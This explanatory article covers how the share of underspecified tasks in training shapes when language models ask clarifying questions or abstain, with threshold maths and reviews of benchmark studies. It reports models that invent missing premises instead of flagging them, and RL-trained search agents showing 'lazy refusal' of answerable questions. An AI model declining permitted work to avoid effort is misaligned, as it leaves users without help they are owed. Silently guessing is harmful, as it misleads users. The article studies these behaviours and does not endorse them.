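# Mixing fully specified and underspecified tasks to teach language models when not to ask

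## What is the model being taught, and what goes into the training mix?

Clarification training teaches a language model when to ask its user a question before acting. Language models now make bookings, write software and run commands on servers for people, who often leave out details when they assign these tasks. A model can ask about a missing detail or guess it. It can also ask when nothing is missing, which wastes the user's time and tries their patience. Developers want the model to ask only when a question is useful, and one of the main ways they teach this is by training it on a mix of complete tasks and tasks that lack a detail. They have to decide what fraction of the tasks should be incomplete, how much to remove from them, and whether the model should see the same task in both forms.

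Suppose an assistant can use a restaurant's booking system. "Book a table for four at Luca's this Friday at 7:30 pm" is a fully specified task because it includes every detail the assistant needs, so the assistant should book the table. Without the time, the task is underspecified, and the assistant should ask for the time. A task is also underspecified if a needed detail is ambiguous. For example, "half seven" means 7:30 to an English diner, but a German diner may be thinking of *halb sieben*, which is 6:30. Two versions of a task that differ only in whether a key detail is present form a matched pair.

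To ask only when it should, a model must notice that something is missing and then act on it. Many models seem to be weaker at the second. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) drew 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous and unambiguous trivia questions, and tested models on them in two ways, by asking whether each question was ambiguous and by asking the question itself. The models recognised ambiguity but still rarely asked for clarification. So a good part of clarification training is moving the asking threshold, which is how strong the signs of a missing detail must be before the model asks instead of proceeding.

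*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses an explicit number as the threshold for asking. Its prompt tells an agent to rate from 0 to 1 how much a request leaves open, and says it must ask once the rating reaches a set value. A rating of 0.5 means the request leaves open at least one choice on which the user probably has an unstated preference, so the booking without a time would presumably rate 0.5 or more. When a model learns when to ask through training, the threshold is instead implicit in its behaviour, and the training mix is one of the things that shift it.

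### How to make an underspecified episode

An episode is one training task, from the user's request to the model's final answer or action, including any questions in between. Real vague requests make poor episodes because there is usually no record of what the user had in mind. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) left naturally vague bug reports out of their test because, without a verified complete version, they could not tell whether a better result came from supplying the missing information or from something else.

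Developers therefore start with complete tasks and remove information from them. For the restaurant, they start with the full request and the booking that would satisfy it, and a program or another language model deletes the time. The model in training receives the shortened request. A simulated user, played by a language model, receives the full request and answers the trained model's questions. If the trained model asks what time, the simulated user replies 7:30. If it asks about allergies, which the full request doesn't mention, a well-built simulated user replies that it does not have that information. The episode ends with a booking, and a scorer compares it with the one the full request called for.

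The deletion can be simple or elaborate. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) took passages paired with questions, removed every sentence that overlapped the text supporting the answer, and kept the original passage as the complete version. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming problems, used a language model to rewrite clear problems so that a goal or premise was missing or a term was ambiguous. The withholding level is the number of details the rewrite removes, or the importance of the part it removes.

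Deleting a detail makes a task underspecified only if the detail mattered. If Luca's has a single sitting on Fridays, a Friday booking request is complete without a time. One way to check whether a detail mattered is to measure how often a model fails when it can't ask. The details deleted from ClarEval's rewritten problems clearly did matter. The blog article *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026) reports that the baseline solved 8.94% of those problems, and 89.02% once it had the clarified versions.

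### Two errors and how to count them

The assistant can err by guessing a missing detail, such as booking Luca's for 8 pm when the request gives no time, or by asking for a detail the request already contains. The hit rate is how often the model asks when the task is underspecified. The unneeded-question rate is how often it asks when the task is fully specified. The selectivity gap is the hit rate minus the unneeded-question rate. The table shows invented counts for four assistants, each given 100 booking requests without a time and 100 with one.

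| Assistant | Asked, time missing (of 100) | Asked, time given (of 100) | Hit rate | Unneeded-question rate | Selectivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Selective | 80 | 15 | 80% | 15% | 65 points |

Only the last assistant behaves differently depending on whether the request includes a time, and only the gap shows this. Many papers instead report accuracy, the share of all tasks on which the model chose correctly between asking and proceeding. Accuracy depends on the mix of tasks in the test. An assistant that always asks scores 50% when half the requests lack a time and 90% when nine in ten do, though it is no more skilled in the second case.

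The hit rate alone is no more reliable. *CLEAT* (2026), a method for training agents to clarify, reached a hit rate of 85.6% on a benchmark of vague and complete instructions, with an accuracy of 83.95% over both kinds. Other methods in the same comparison had similar hit rates but quite different accuracies. Neither rate measures whether the question was a good one. An assistant that gets the request without a time and asks how many people are coming still scores a hit. *CONTRA* (2026), a system for asking questions before writing code, defines unnecessary questions more strictly, including any question that is unrelated to the task or already answered by the request or the user's earlier replies.

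A model can also abstain, which means declining to answer, for example with "I don't know", without asking for the missing detail. Most controlled experiments on training mixes concern abstention. Applying their results to asking requires some care, because a model that abstains ends the episode with no booking, while one that asks can still get it right.

### Three ways to train on a mix

The fraction of training episodes that are underspecified is the underspecified share, written π. What it does depends partly on the training method.

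- In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model requests together with the reply they want, and adjust it to make those replies more probable. The target for the request without a time is a question, and the target for the complete one is a booking. The model imitates, so π fixes how often the examples contain a question.
- In preference training, each example holds a request and two replies, one marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse. For the incomplete booking "What time?" beats a booking at 8 pm, and for the complete one the booking beats the question. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a widely used version.
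- In reinforcement learning, nobody writes the target. The model tries an episode, often several times, and receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. Training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Here the simulated user has to answer live, since no one knows in advance what the model will ask.

### Why the mix needs complete tasks

Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning and includes only bookings with the time removed. A correct booking earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and each question subtracts 0.1. A guessed time is correct in one case out of four. An assistant that never asks averages 0.25. One that always asks averages 0.9, and so does one that asks only when the time is missing, because in this set the time is always missing. The training set therefore gives no higher reward for asking selectively than for always asking, which is the simpler habit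 to learn.

When half the episodes are complete, the assistant that always asks still averages 0.9, while the selective one earns 1 on the complete half and averages 0.95. The difference of 0.05 is the penalty for a question times the fraction of complete tasks, and it is the only incentive to be selective. It is small next to the 0.275 that separates always asking from never asking, so a model may well learn to ask on every task first and learn to hold back slowly or not at all. If questions carry no penalty, always asking ties with selective asking at any mix, so adding complete tasks does nothing to discourage unnecessary questions.

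Supervised and preference training need no penalty for questions, since the examples mark a question as wrong when the task is fully specified. Without fully specified tasks, though, they have the same weakness. If every target is a question, the model learns to answer booking requests with questions.

A model trained only on fully specified tasks learns the opposite, that asking a question never helps. This is probably closer to how developers have trained most coding agents, which *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) describes as "largely optimized for autonomous execution".

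### How well untreated models tell the two apart

Ambig-SWE offers one of the clearer measurements of how models handle underspecified tasks before this kind of training. Vijayvargiya and colleagues started with the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which are real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. Human annotators had judged these tasks sufficiently specified. An agent has to change the code so that a set of tests passes. For each report, the researchers had GPT-4o write a summary meant to convey the general problem but be too abstract to solve. On average, the summaries keep about 18% of the original words. A second GPT-4o played the person who filed the report. It had the full text and could also supply the names of the files that needed changing.

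The first experiment compared three settings: the full report, the summary with no chance to ask, and the summary with an instruction to ask. All six models solved significantly more tasks when told to question the simulated user than when they could not ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

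In the second experiment, the model chose whether to ask questions. Each report appeared at random in its full or summarised form, and the instructions encouraged questions at one of three strengths. The neutral version told the model to ask if anything was unclear and otherwise go ahead; the strongest told it to skip questions only when it was 100% certain. The paper gives false-positive and false-negative rates, which are converted to the measures above in the following table. Each cell shows hit rate − unneeded-question rate = selectivity gap, in percentage points.

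| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 − 8 = 48 | 58 − 10 = 48 | 82 − 3 = 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19 − 0 = 19 | 91 − 24 = 67 | 90 − 36 = 54 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 34 − 6 = 28 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69 − 30 = 39 | 17 − 8 = 9 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 − 46 = −3 | 91 − 95 = −4 | 94 − 93 = 1 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

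Qwen 3 Coder never asked, and Llama asked about nearly everything when encouraged to, yet their accuracies were almost the same, around 50%. Between the moderate and the strong prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more willing to ask but no better at judging when to. Its hit rate stayed at about 90%, while its rate of unneeded questions rose from 24% to 36%. DeepSeek-v2 asked less as the prompts urged it more strongly to ask. Only Claude Sonnet 4 responded to the strongest prompt by asking useful questions more often and unneeded ones less often.

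Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that prompting is not enough and that models need dedicated training. The table supports the first claim for five of the six models but offers less support for the second, because the researchers did no training. The experiment may also overstate how well models detect missing information, since a summary that has lost four fifths of its words looks different from a full report, while a request that lacks only a time does not. It could also understate that ability, because it counted questions only in the first three turns, on the reasoning that models rarely recover if they fail to engage early. An agent that reads the code first and asks later would be counted as having missed the gap.

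The limits of a three-turn window matter more for newer models. Edwards and Schuster tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on an underspecified variant of SWE-bench Verified. A single agent solved 61.20% of the tasks, and a system with a separate agent to look for missing information solved 69.40%. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*, which summarises a June 2026 revision of their paper, the single agent asked 43.9% of its questions late in its work, where a three-turn window would probably miss them.

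In the same article, the two-agent system had a hit rate of 68.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 87% with the open-weight Kimi K2.6. Kimi asked 8.71 questions per task to Claude's 3.06, but its overall success rate was no higher. Claude solved 76.92% of the tasks where it did not ask, about the same as the 77.56% for a baseline that could not ask, so the summaries had probably not removed anything essential from those tasks. These figures come only from underspecified tasks, so an agent that asked every time would have had a perfect hit rate.

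Other tests cover more recent models on different tasks. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents vague instructions for operating servers. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked questions in 38.3% or 44.5% of runs, depending on the software around it, and DeepSeek-v4 did so in 1.7%. *LHAW* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 on long tasks with details removed and an optional tool for asking the user. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tested models including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on 100 software projects with incomplete requirements. Its two headline scores measure whether the finished software passes its tests and how well the agent did on questions about the requirements, but neither measures how often the agent asks unneeded questions.

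Another difficulty in repeating Ambig-SWE with current models is that they may remember the details missing from a request and so have nothing to ask. Vals AI, which publishes benchmark results, has archived SWE-bench Verified, and its table shows Claude Opus 5 solving between 90% and 100% of the complete tasks in every difficulty band. Vijayvargiya and colleagues already suspected that some successes on the summaries came from data leakage, and they saw Qwen 3 Coder fill gaps from its own knowledge.

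## Why would the share of underspecified tasks change when a model asks?

Requests rarely make it obvious that something is missing. "Book Luca's for four on Friday, same time as before" is complete if the assistant can look up the last booking and incomplete if it can't. The assistant has to decide whether the wording gives it enough evidence to justify a question. How much evidence it should require depends on how often requests are incomplete, and a model in clarification training learns that frequency from the share of underspecified tasks.

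### Deriving the threshold

Let an unneeded question cost c_q, and let proceeding when a detail is missing cost c_g on average, counting the guesses that happen to be right. The other two outcomes, a needed question and a complete task done without one, cost nothing. (A needed question does take some of the user's time, but c_g can absorb that, since only the difference between asking and guessing matters.) If p is the probability that a detail is missing, asking costs (1 − p) × c_q on average and proceeding costs p × c_g. Asking is cheaper when

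p / (1 − p) > c_q / c_g

With c_q = 1 and c_g = 3, the model should ask once p passes 25%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule for any two-way decision and shows that the costs affect the decision only through the threshold.

The probability p combines how common incomplete requests are with how this particular request looks. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

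p / (1 − p) = π / (1 − π) × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable this wording is among incomplete requests than among complete ones. Putting the two lines together gives the asking threshold:

ask when the likelihood ratio > (c_q / c_g) × (1 − π) / π

With penalties of 1 and 3, the right-hand side is 1/3 when half the episodes are underspecified and nine times higher, at 3, when a tenth are. A model fitted to the first mix should therefore ask unless the wording fits a complete request more than three times better than an incomplete one, while a model fitted to the second should ask only if the wording fits an incomplete request more than three times better than a complete one.

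### A worked example

Suppose a single score summarizes the evidence that a request is incomplete. Complete requests average 0 and incomplete ones average 1.5, and scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The two groups overlap too much for any threshold to separate them cleanly. The table shows where a perfectly fitted model would put its threshold at four training shares. The last two columns give the total penalty for its mistakes over 1,000 requests at two values of the base rate in use, which is the fraction of requests to the deployed model that are underspecified.

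| Underspecified share in training | Asks when score exceeds | Hit rate | Unneeded-question rate | Selectivity gap | Cost at a 10% base rate | Cost at a 50% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.48 | 50.7% | 6.9% | 43.8 points | 210 | 774 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77.3% | 22.7% | 54.7 points | 272 | 453 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 93.1% | 49.3% | 43.8 points | 464 | 350 |
| 75% | −0.71 | 98.7% | 76.3% | 22.4 points | 690 | 401 |

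At a 10% base rate, 100 of the 1,000 requests lack a detail. The model trained at 50% guesses on only 7 of them but asks about 444 of the 900 complete requests, for a total penalty of 464. The model trained at 10% guesses on 49 and asks 62 unneeded questions, for a total of 210. An assistant that never asked would have a penalty of 300, so training on an even mix is worse than not teaching the model to ask at all. If half of real requests are incomplete, however, the model trained at 10% has more than twice the penalty of the one trained at 50%.

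The selectivity gap doesn't help in choosing between these two models because it is 43.8 points for both. The gap is wider for thresholds near the middle, regardless of the costs or the base rate. A developer who picks the mix with the widest gap would therefore choose 25%, which doesn't have the lowest cost in either cost column.

### Sensitivity and threshold are separate

In every row of the table, the averages for complete and incomplete requests are 1.5 apart. The share changed how readily the model asks and did nothing to its ability to tell the two kinds of request apart. Signal-detection theory, which began as a way to study how observers pick out faint signals, has a measure for each. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply them to language models deciding whether to act. In the terms used here,

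sensitivity (d′) = z(hit rate) − z(unneeded-question rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(unneeded-question rate)]

where z converts a rate into standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(93.1%) is about 1.48. A positive criterion means the model is reluctant. For the models trained at 50% and 10%, d′ is 1.5 both times, while the criterion is −0.73 for the first and +0.73 for the second.

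A d′ of 1.5 is plausible for a real model. Claude Sonnet 4's rates with the neutral prompt in Ambig-SWE, 56% and 8%, give a d′ of about 1.56 and a criterion of +0.63. It was about as good at telling the requests apart as the imaginary model, and nearly as reluctant to ask as the version trained at 10%.

Dong and colleagues show why the distinction matters using When2Call, a benchmark that tests how well a model decides when to use a tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly the same balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracies on examples that need the tool and examples that don't), at 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. Training both models to call the tool more often would help Gemma but harm Phi.

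They also moved the threshold on its own by steering, which means adding a fixed direction to a model's internal activations. Steering made Mistral-24B call tools on 55% of examples, up from 37%, and lowered its criterion from +0.39 to −0.13. Its accuracy fell by about 3 points. When they trained models to imitate steered copies of themselves, the criterion moved in all four models they tried, with no significant change in sensitivity.

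Ordinary supervised training on the right answers, by contrast, raised sensitivity and also moved the criterion. Clarification training is closer to this case. The model learns from the examples what a missing detail looks like, and from their share how common missing details are, so both sensitivity and the criterion will probably change in a real run. These experiments concern tool use and yes/no questions about physical situations, and Dong and colleagues did not vary the share of examples, so the results support the distinction between sensitivity and criterion more than the exact formula.

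### Correcting for a mismatch

If the developer knows the base rate in use, the arithmetic above also gives a repair. Elkan proved how a probability learned at one base rate should change at another, and Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give an equivalent formula for any number of classes. For two classes it is simplest in odds. With b for the base rate in use,

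corrected odds = model's odds × [b / (1 − b)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)]

For the model trained at 50% and used at 10%, the correction divides the estimated odds of a missing detail by nine. An estimate of 50% corresponds to a true probability of 10%, and an estimate of 75% to a true probability of 25%. Asking becomes worthwhile at a true probability of 25% under these penalties, so this model should ask only when its own estimate passes 75%. That change lowers its penalty from 464 to 210, the same as if it had trained at 10%.

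Saerens and colleagues tested the correction on artificial data with two classes. They trained a small neural network on 500 examples of each class and tested it on new sets with different proportions. When the first class made up 10% of the new set, the uncorrected network was right 90.1% of the time, barely better than the 90% it would have scored by always choosing the more common class. The correction raised accuracy to 94.0%. When the new base rate is unknown, their procedure estimates it by correcting the network's outputs using the training proportions, averaging the corrected outputs, and repeating until the estimate settles. It estimated 14.7% when the true rate was 10%, but still reached 93.6% accuracy.

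Changing the share can also replace explicit costs. A model that learns by imitating examples has no c_q or c_g, so it in effect treats both mistakes as equally bad. Elkan gives a factor for scaling the number of examples in one class so that such a model acts as though the costs were unequal. For costs of 1 and 3, the factor is one third, applied to the complete requests. A developer who expects 100 incomplete requests for every 900 complete ones should therefore keep 300 of the complete ones, which makes the underspecified share 25%. If a reinforcement-learning reward already includes the 3-to-1 costs, raising the share as well counts them twice. The 25% row of the table shows the result, a cost of 272 instead of 210.

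Elkan recommended training on the data as they come and then applying the costs to the probabilities, because he argued that rebalancing has little effect on the classifiers that Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce. That advice is harder to follow with a language model, which ordinarily just asks or doesn't, without reporting a probability that a detail is missing. If an agent rates how much a request leaves open, like the one with the explicit threshold of 0.5, its rating can be corrected, provided the rating is meaningful. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that the iterative method of estimating the base rate needs a classifier that is reasonably accurate and fully calibrated, so that the things it calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time.

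A more serious condition is that only the proportions may change between training and use. Incomplete requests must look the same in both, and so must complete ones. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) uses a hypothetical medical study to show how this can fail. The study compares all the liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who don't have the disease. The patients differ from the others in having cancer, but also in having sought out a specialist and received the right tests. No adjustment for the proportion of patients removes that second difference.

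The same problem can arise when developers make incomplete tasks by deleting information from complete ones. If a language model writes all the shortened requests and people wrote all the complete ones, the trained model may learn to ask whenever a request reads like a language model's summary. Applying the formula will then adjust how often the model reacts to that style instead of to missing information.

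### When the share matters less, or matters differently

The better a model can tell complete requests from incomplete ones, the less the share matters. If the two averages in the example were 4 apart instead of 1.5, going from a 50% share to a 10% share would lower the hit rate only from 98.9% to 95.8%, and the unneeded-question rate from 4.2% to 1.1%. If the two distributions didn't overlap, the likelihood ratio would always be zero or infinite, and the best policy would be the same at any share above 0% and below 100%. A developer whose incomplete tasks are obviously incomplete might therefore see almost no effect from changing the mix, and wrongly conclude that the mix won't matter with real users.

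Current agents seem to be far from that limit. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was sound, and the other had a single flaw, such as a missing parameter or a failing tool. To pass a pair, an agent had to act on the sound task and refuse or ask on the flawed one. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs. The imaginary model with a d′ of 1.5 would pass at most 60%, given an ideal threshold and independent errors on the two tasks. This comparison is only a rough guide to sensitivity, since an agent can also fail the sound task by taking the wrong action.

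The formula describes where a fully trained model should end up, but in reinforcement learning a model learns only from what it tries, so a model that never asks has no rewarded question to learn from. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO, a common method that samples several replies to each prompt, eight in this case, and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. If all eight replies guess and score zero, the model learns nothing about asking from that group.

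How often a group contains a question depends on how willing the model is to ask when training starts. If it asks on 0.5% of incomplete tasks, at most 4% of groups of eight will contain a question. In a run of 1,000 prompts, that is about 4 useful groups when the underspecified share is 10% and about 20 when it is 50%. Each has a strong effect, because a lone success among eight is roughly two and a half standard deviations above its group's average. As the model asks more often, more groups contain a question, and its rate of asking rises faster. A low share can therefore leave the model not asking at all when training stops, even if, by the formula, it should ask about half the time. In the next section's experiments, researchers varied only the share, so the results reflect both this effect and the change in the ideal threshold.

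### Models that detect a gap and answer anyway

All of this assumes that the model uses the evidence it has when it decides whether to ask. Studies that measure recognition and behaviour separately give the best evidence on whether it does. *Knowing but Not Showing* is one such study, and its annotators marked 575 of the trivia questions as ambiguous and 425 as clear. The table gives the results for five of its ten models, without background passages in the prompt. The d′ column applies the formula above to the published judgement rates.

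| Model | Judged ambiguous, when ambiguous | Judged ambiguous, when clear | d′ of the judgement | Asked, when ambiguous | Asked, when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.53 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.55 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.65 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 0.63 | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 0.19 | 4.9% | 5.4% |

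None of the ten models asked clarifying questions about more than 4.9% of the ambiguous questions. Adding retrieved Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 2.3% to 0.3%.

The word "knowing" in the title somewhat overstates the models' ability, though. GPT-4o identified 80% of the ambiguous questions, but it also called 62% of the clear ones ambiguous. GPT-4 identified only 15% of the ambiguous questions, but its sensitivity is almost the same as GPT-4o's, and the two differ mainly in how readily they call a question ambiguous. Even the best d′ here is less than half of that in the worked example. If these models asked whenever they judged a question ambiguous, they would ask many unneeded questions. A higher share of underspecified tasks could therefore get them to ask without making them selective about when to do so.

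The paper attributes the gap to training that rewards replies human raters find helpful, which would amount to a mix of tasks where asking is almost never rewarded. It didn't train any models to test this explanation, and the gap may partly come from the prompts, since one told the models to look for ambiguity and the other told them to answer. The models are also old by now.

Gu and colleagues trained two open reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They gave the models questions with a missing premise, such as a sum about leftover pizza that never gives the number of slices. A judge model checked whether the reasoning identified the missing premise and whether the final answer abstained. They trained the models to abstain rather than ask, so the results apply to asking only by analogy.

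Before training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B detected that a premise was missing in 45.3% of the flawed questions and abstained on 18.6%. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking detected this in 52.9% and abstained on 21.1%. Both models abstained on about 40% of the questions where they detected the gap, and usually invented the missing premise instead. Gu and colleagues then ran plain reinforcement learning on a mix of flawed and sound questions. The reward was 1 for abstaining on a flawed question or solving a sound one, and −1 for abstaining on a sound one.

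After this training, the DeepSeek model detected 64.7% of gaps and abstained on 52.7% of flawed questions. Most of the gain came from abstaining more often when it detected a gap. If it had still abstained for only 41% of the gaps it detected, it would have abstained on only 27% of flawed questions. Qwen's abstention rate rose to 63.6%. The paper gives two detection rates for Qwen after this training, 69.4% and 77.8%, but with either one, most of its gain also came from abstaining more often when it detected a gap. So training on a mix can move the threshold, and here it also improved detection, which the simple model holds fixed.

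To close the rest of the gap, Gu and colleagues had the models write a verdict, answerable or unanswerable, before solving each question, and stop if it was unanswerable. With this format, the DeepSeek model abstained on 88.5% of flawed questions and acted on 99.8% of the flaws it noticed. But it also abstained on 7.6% of sound questions, compared with 0.6% after plain reinforcement learning. Its d′, a measure of how well it distinguished flawed questions from sound ones, was 2.58 after plain reinforcement learning and 2.63 with the verdict format. For Qwen, d′ fell from 2.67 to 2.21. These figures are shaky because they rest on error rates close to zero and a single training run for each method. Still, they suggest that the verdict made the models abstain more often without making them better at telling flawed questions from sound ones.

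## What happens when experimenters vary the share?

The experiments that vary the share and hold the rest of the training fixed teach models to abstain rather than ask. The models answer mathematics or trivia questions, some of which lack a needed fact, and the right response to those is "I don't know" or something similar. I have not found an experiment that varies the share when models are learning to ask. *CLEAT* trains agents to clarify, but it compares training methods on vague and complete instructions rather than different shares of them.

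Abstention experiments that vary the share of unanswerable questions are still relevant, because a model learning to abstain, like one learning when to ask, has to notice a gap and decide how much evidence justifies not proceeding. This section uses the unanswerable share, the fraction of training questions with no valid answer, as a proxy for the underspecified share.

### Unanswerable mathematics problems

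Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, took about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and used o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to rewrite some of them so that they could no longer be answered. In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. In the original problem, the list starts at 1, so the erased number is 7. Without that detail, 7, 21 and 37 all fit. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning assumed the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

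The researchers trained four open models with reinforcement learning and replaced 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the problems with unanswerable ones. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, so the models only had to learn when that instruction applied. The reward was 1 for solving an answerable problem or saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else.

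This reward implies a threshold. Let p be the probability that a problem is unanswerable and a the chance that the model would solve it if it were sound. Answering earns (1 − p) × a on average and abstaining earns p, so abstaining pays when

p / (1 − p) > a

The model should abstain once p passes 33% if it solves such problems half the time, and once p passes 9% if it solves them one time in ten, so it needs less evidence to abstain when the problems are harder.

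Training with no unanswerable problems in the mix made the models abstain less often. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the unanswerable problems in UMWP, a set of word problems labelled by people. Afterwards, it abstained on 8%. The table shows the results when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable. The SUM problems are 246 of the o3-mini rewrites that people had checked. GSM8K (school word problems) and AMC 23 (a 2023 competition) contain only answerable problems.

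| Model | Abstained on SUM, 0% → 10% share | Abstained on UMWP, 0% → 10% | Correct on GSM8K, 0% → 10% | Correct on AMC 23, 0% → 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 81% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 8% → 85% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 0% → 79% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 0% → 4% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

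At a 10% share, accuracy fell by five points or less on most of the five sound test sets, a loss that Song and colleagues describe as minimal, but three of the four models lost seven to ten points on AMC 23. That set has only 40 problems, so even a ten-point loss is only four problems, although the researchers averaged eight runs. The 1.5B model had the largest fall, and it hardly ever abstained on mathematics, so unneeded abstention is an unlikely cause. The five points that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost on GSM8K are more concerning, because that set has 1,320 problems and the model's error rate rose by half, from 10% to 15%.

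The paper reports accuracy on the sound problems but not how often the models abstained on them, so the equivalent of the unneeded-question rate is unknown. This gap matters most for the claim that abstention generalizes. After training only on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. But none of the test sets contained answerable factual questions, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to any question outside mathematics would have scored just as well.

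The models differed a great deal at other shares. A 1% share had little effect on any of them. Averaged over the three unanswerable test sets, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on about 80% of questions at a 10% share and 95% at 30%. The 1.5B model abstained on about 15% at a 10% share and 90% at 30%. At 50%, Llama abstained on 98% of unanswerable questions, but its average accuracy on sound problems had fallen from about 36% to 25%. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 55% to 45%, while the instruction-tuned version stayed between 50% and 53% at every share.

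Some of the loss at high shares may come from bad labels. Two of the researchers checked 300 of o3-mini's rewrites and judged 86.93% correct, though their agreement was only moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.519, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). If the other 13% could still be solved, training would reward "I don't know" instead of the right answer on about 1.4% of all solvable problems at a 10% share, and on about 12% at a 50% share. At that higher share, even a model that could spot every unsolvable problem would get more reward by abstaining on any solvable problem it solved less than 13% of the time.

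### Search agents and the importance of the starting model

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, varied the share in three kinds of training for one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their agent answers questions that need several linked facts by searching Wikipedia, and it may reply "not enough information". The shares were 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% in each kind of training:

- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitated search sessions by a stronger model and the stated share of the sessions ended in a refusal.
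- Reinforcement learning from scratch, in which the untouched model practised on a mix that included unanswerable questions, with a reward of 1 or 0.
- Reinforcement learning after supervised training, with the same kind of mix, but starting from a model that had first imitated 5,000 successful search sessions.

The test questions all have answers, so these figures show how often the agent abstains when it could have answered, but they don't measure how well it detects unanswerable questions. Some of the abstentions are still reasonable, since a search can fail to find the evidence.

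Supervised training taught the agent to abstain occasionally, and fairly selectively. At a 10% share, it abstained on 10.9% of test questions, but its rate of correct answers fell by only half a percentage point, so nearly all the new abstentions must have replaced wrong answers. Larger shares made little difference, with abstention rates of 13.1% and then 10.7%. Zhang, Fan and colleagues consider this a failure to learn the boundary, though it is the setting in which abstaining reduced correct answers the least.

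As the share rose from 10% to 20% to 30%, an agent trained with reinforcement learning from scratch abstained on 6.0%, 29.3% and 52.2% of questions, and its accuracy fell from 48.3% to 42.5% to 30.5%. So between 20% and 30%, more than half of the extra abstentions replaced answers that would have been correct. The researchers call this behavior "lazy refusal" because declining takes one short reply, while a search takes up to 20 turns and may still go wrong.

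Judged by the threshold p / (1 − p) > a, the agent also seems to have responded sensibly to its reward. In a 30% mix, the odds that a question is unanswerable are 0.43 before the agent learns anything about it. If it can't tell an unanswerable question from a hard one, it should abstain on any question it solves less than 43% of the time. Without unanswerable questions in training, the agent solved 27.4% of MuSiQue, the hardest of the three test sets, 52.1% of 2WikiMultiHopQA and 62.0% of HotpotQA. After training with the 30% mix, it abstained on 75.1% of MuSiQue, 44.9% of 2WikiMultiHopQA and 36.7% of HotpotQA. The rule alone would not lead it to abstain so often on the two easier sets, so laziness or simple overgeneralization probably contributed too.

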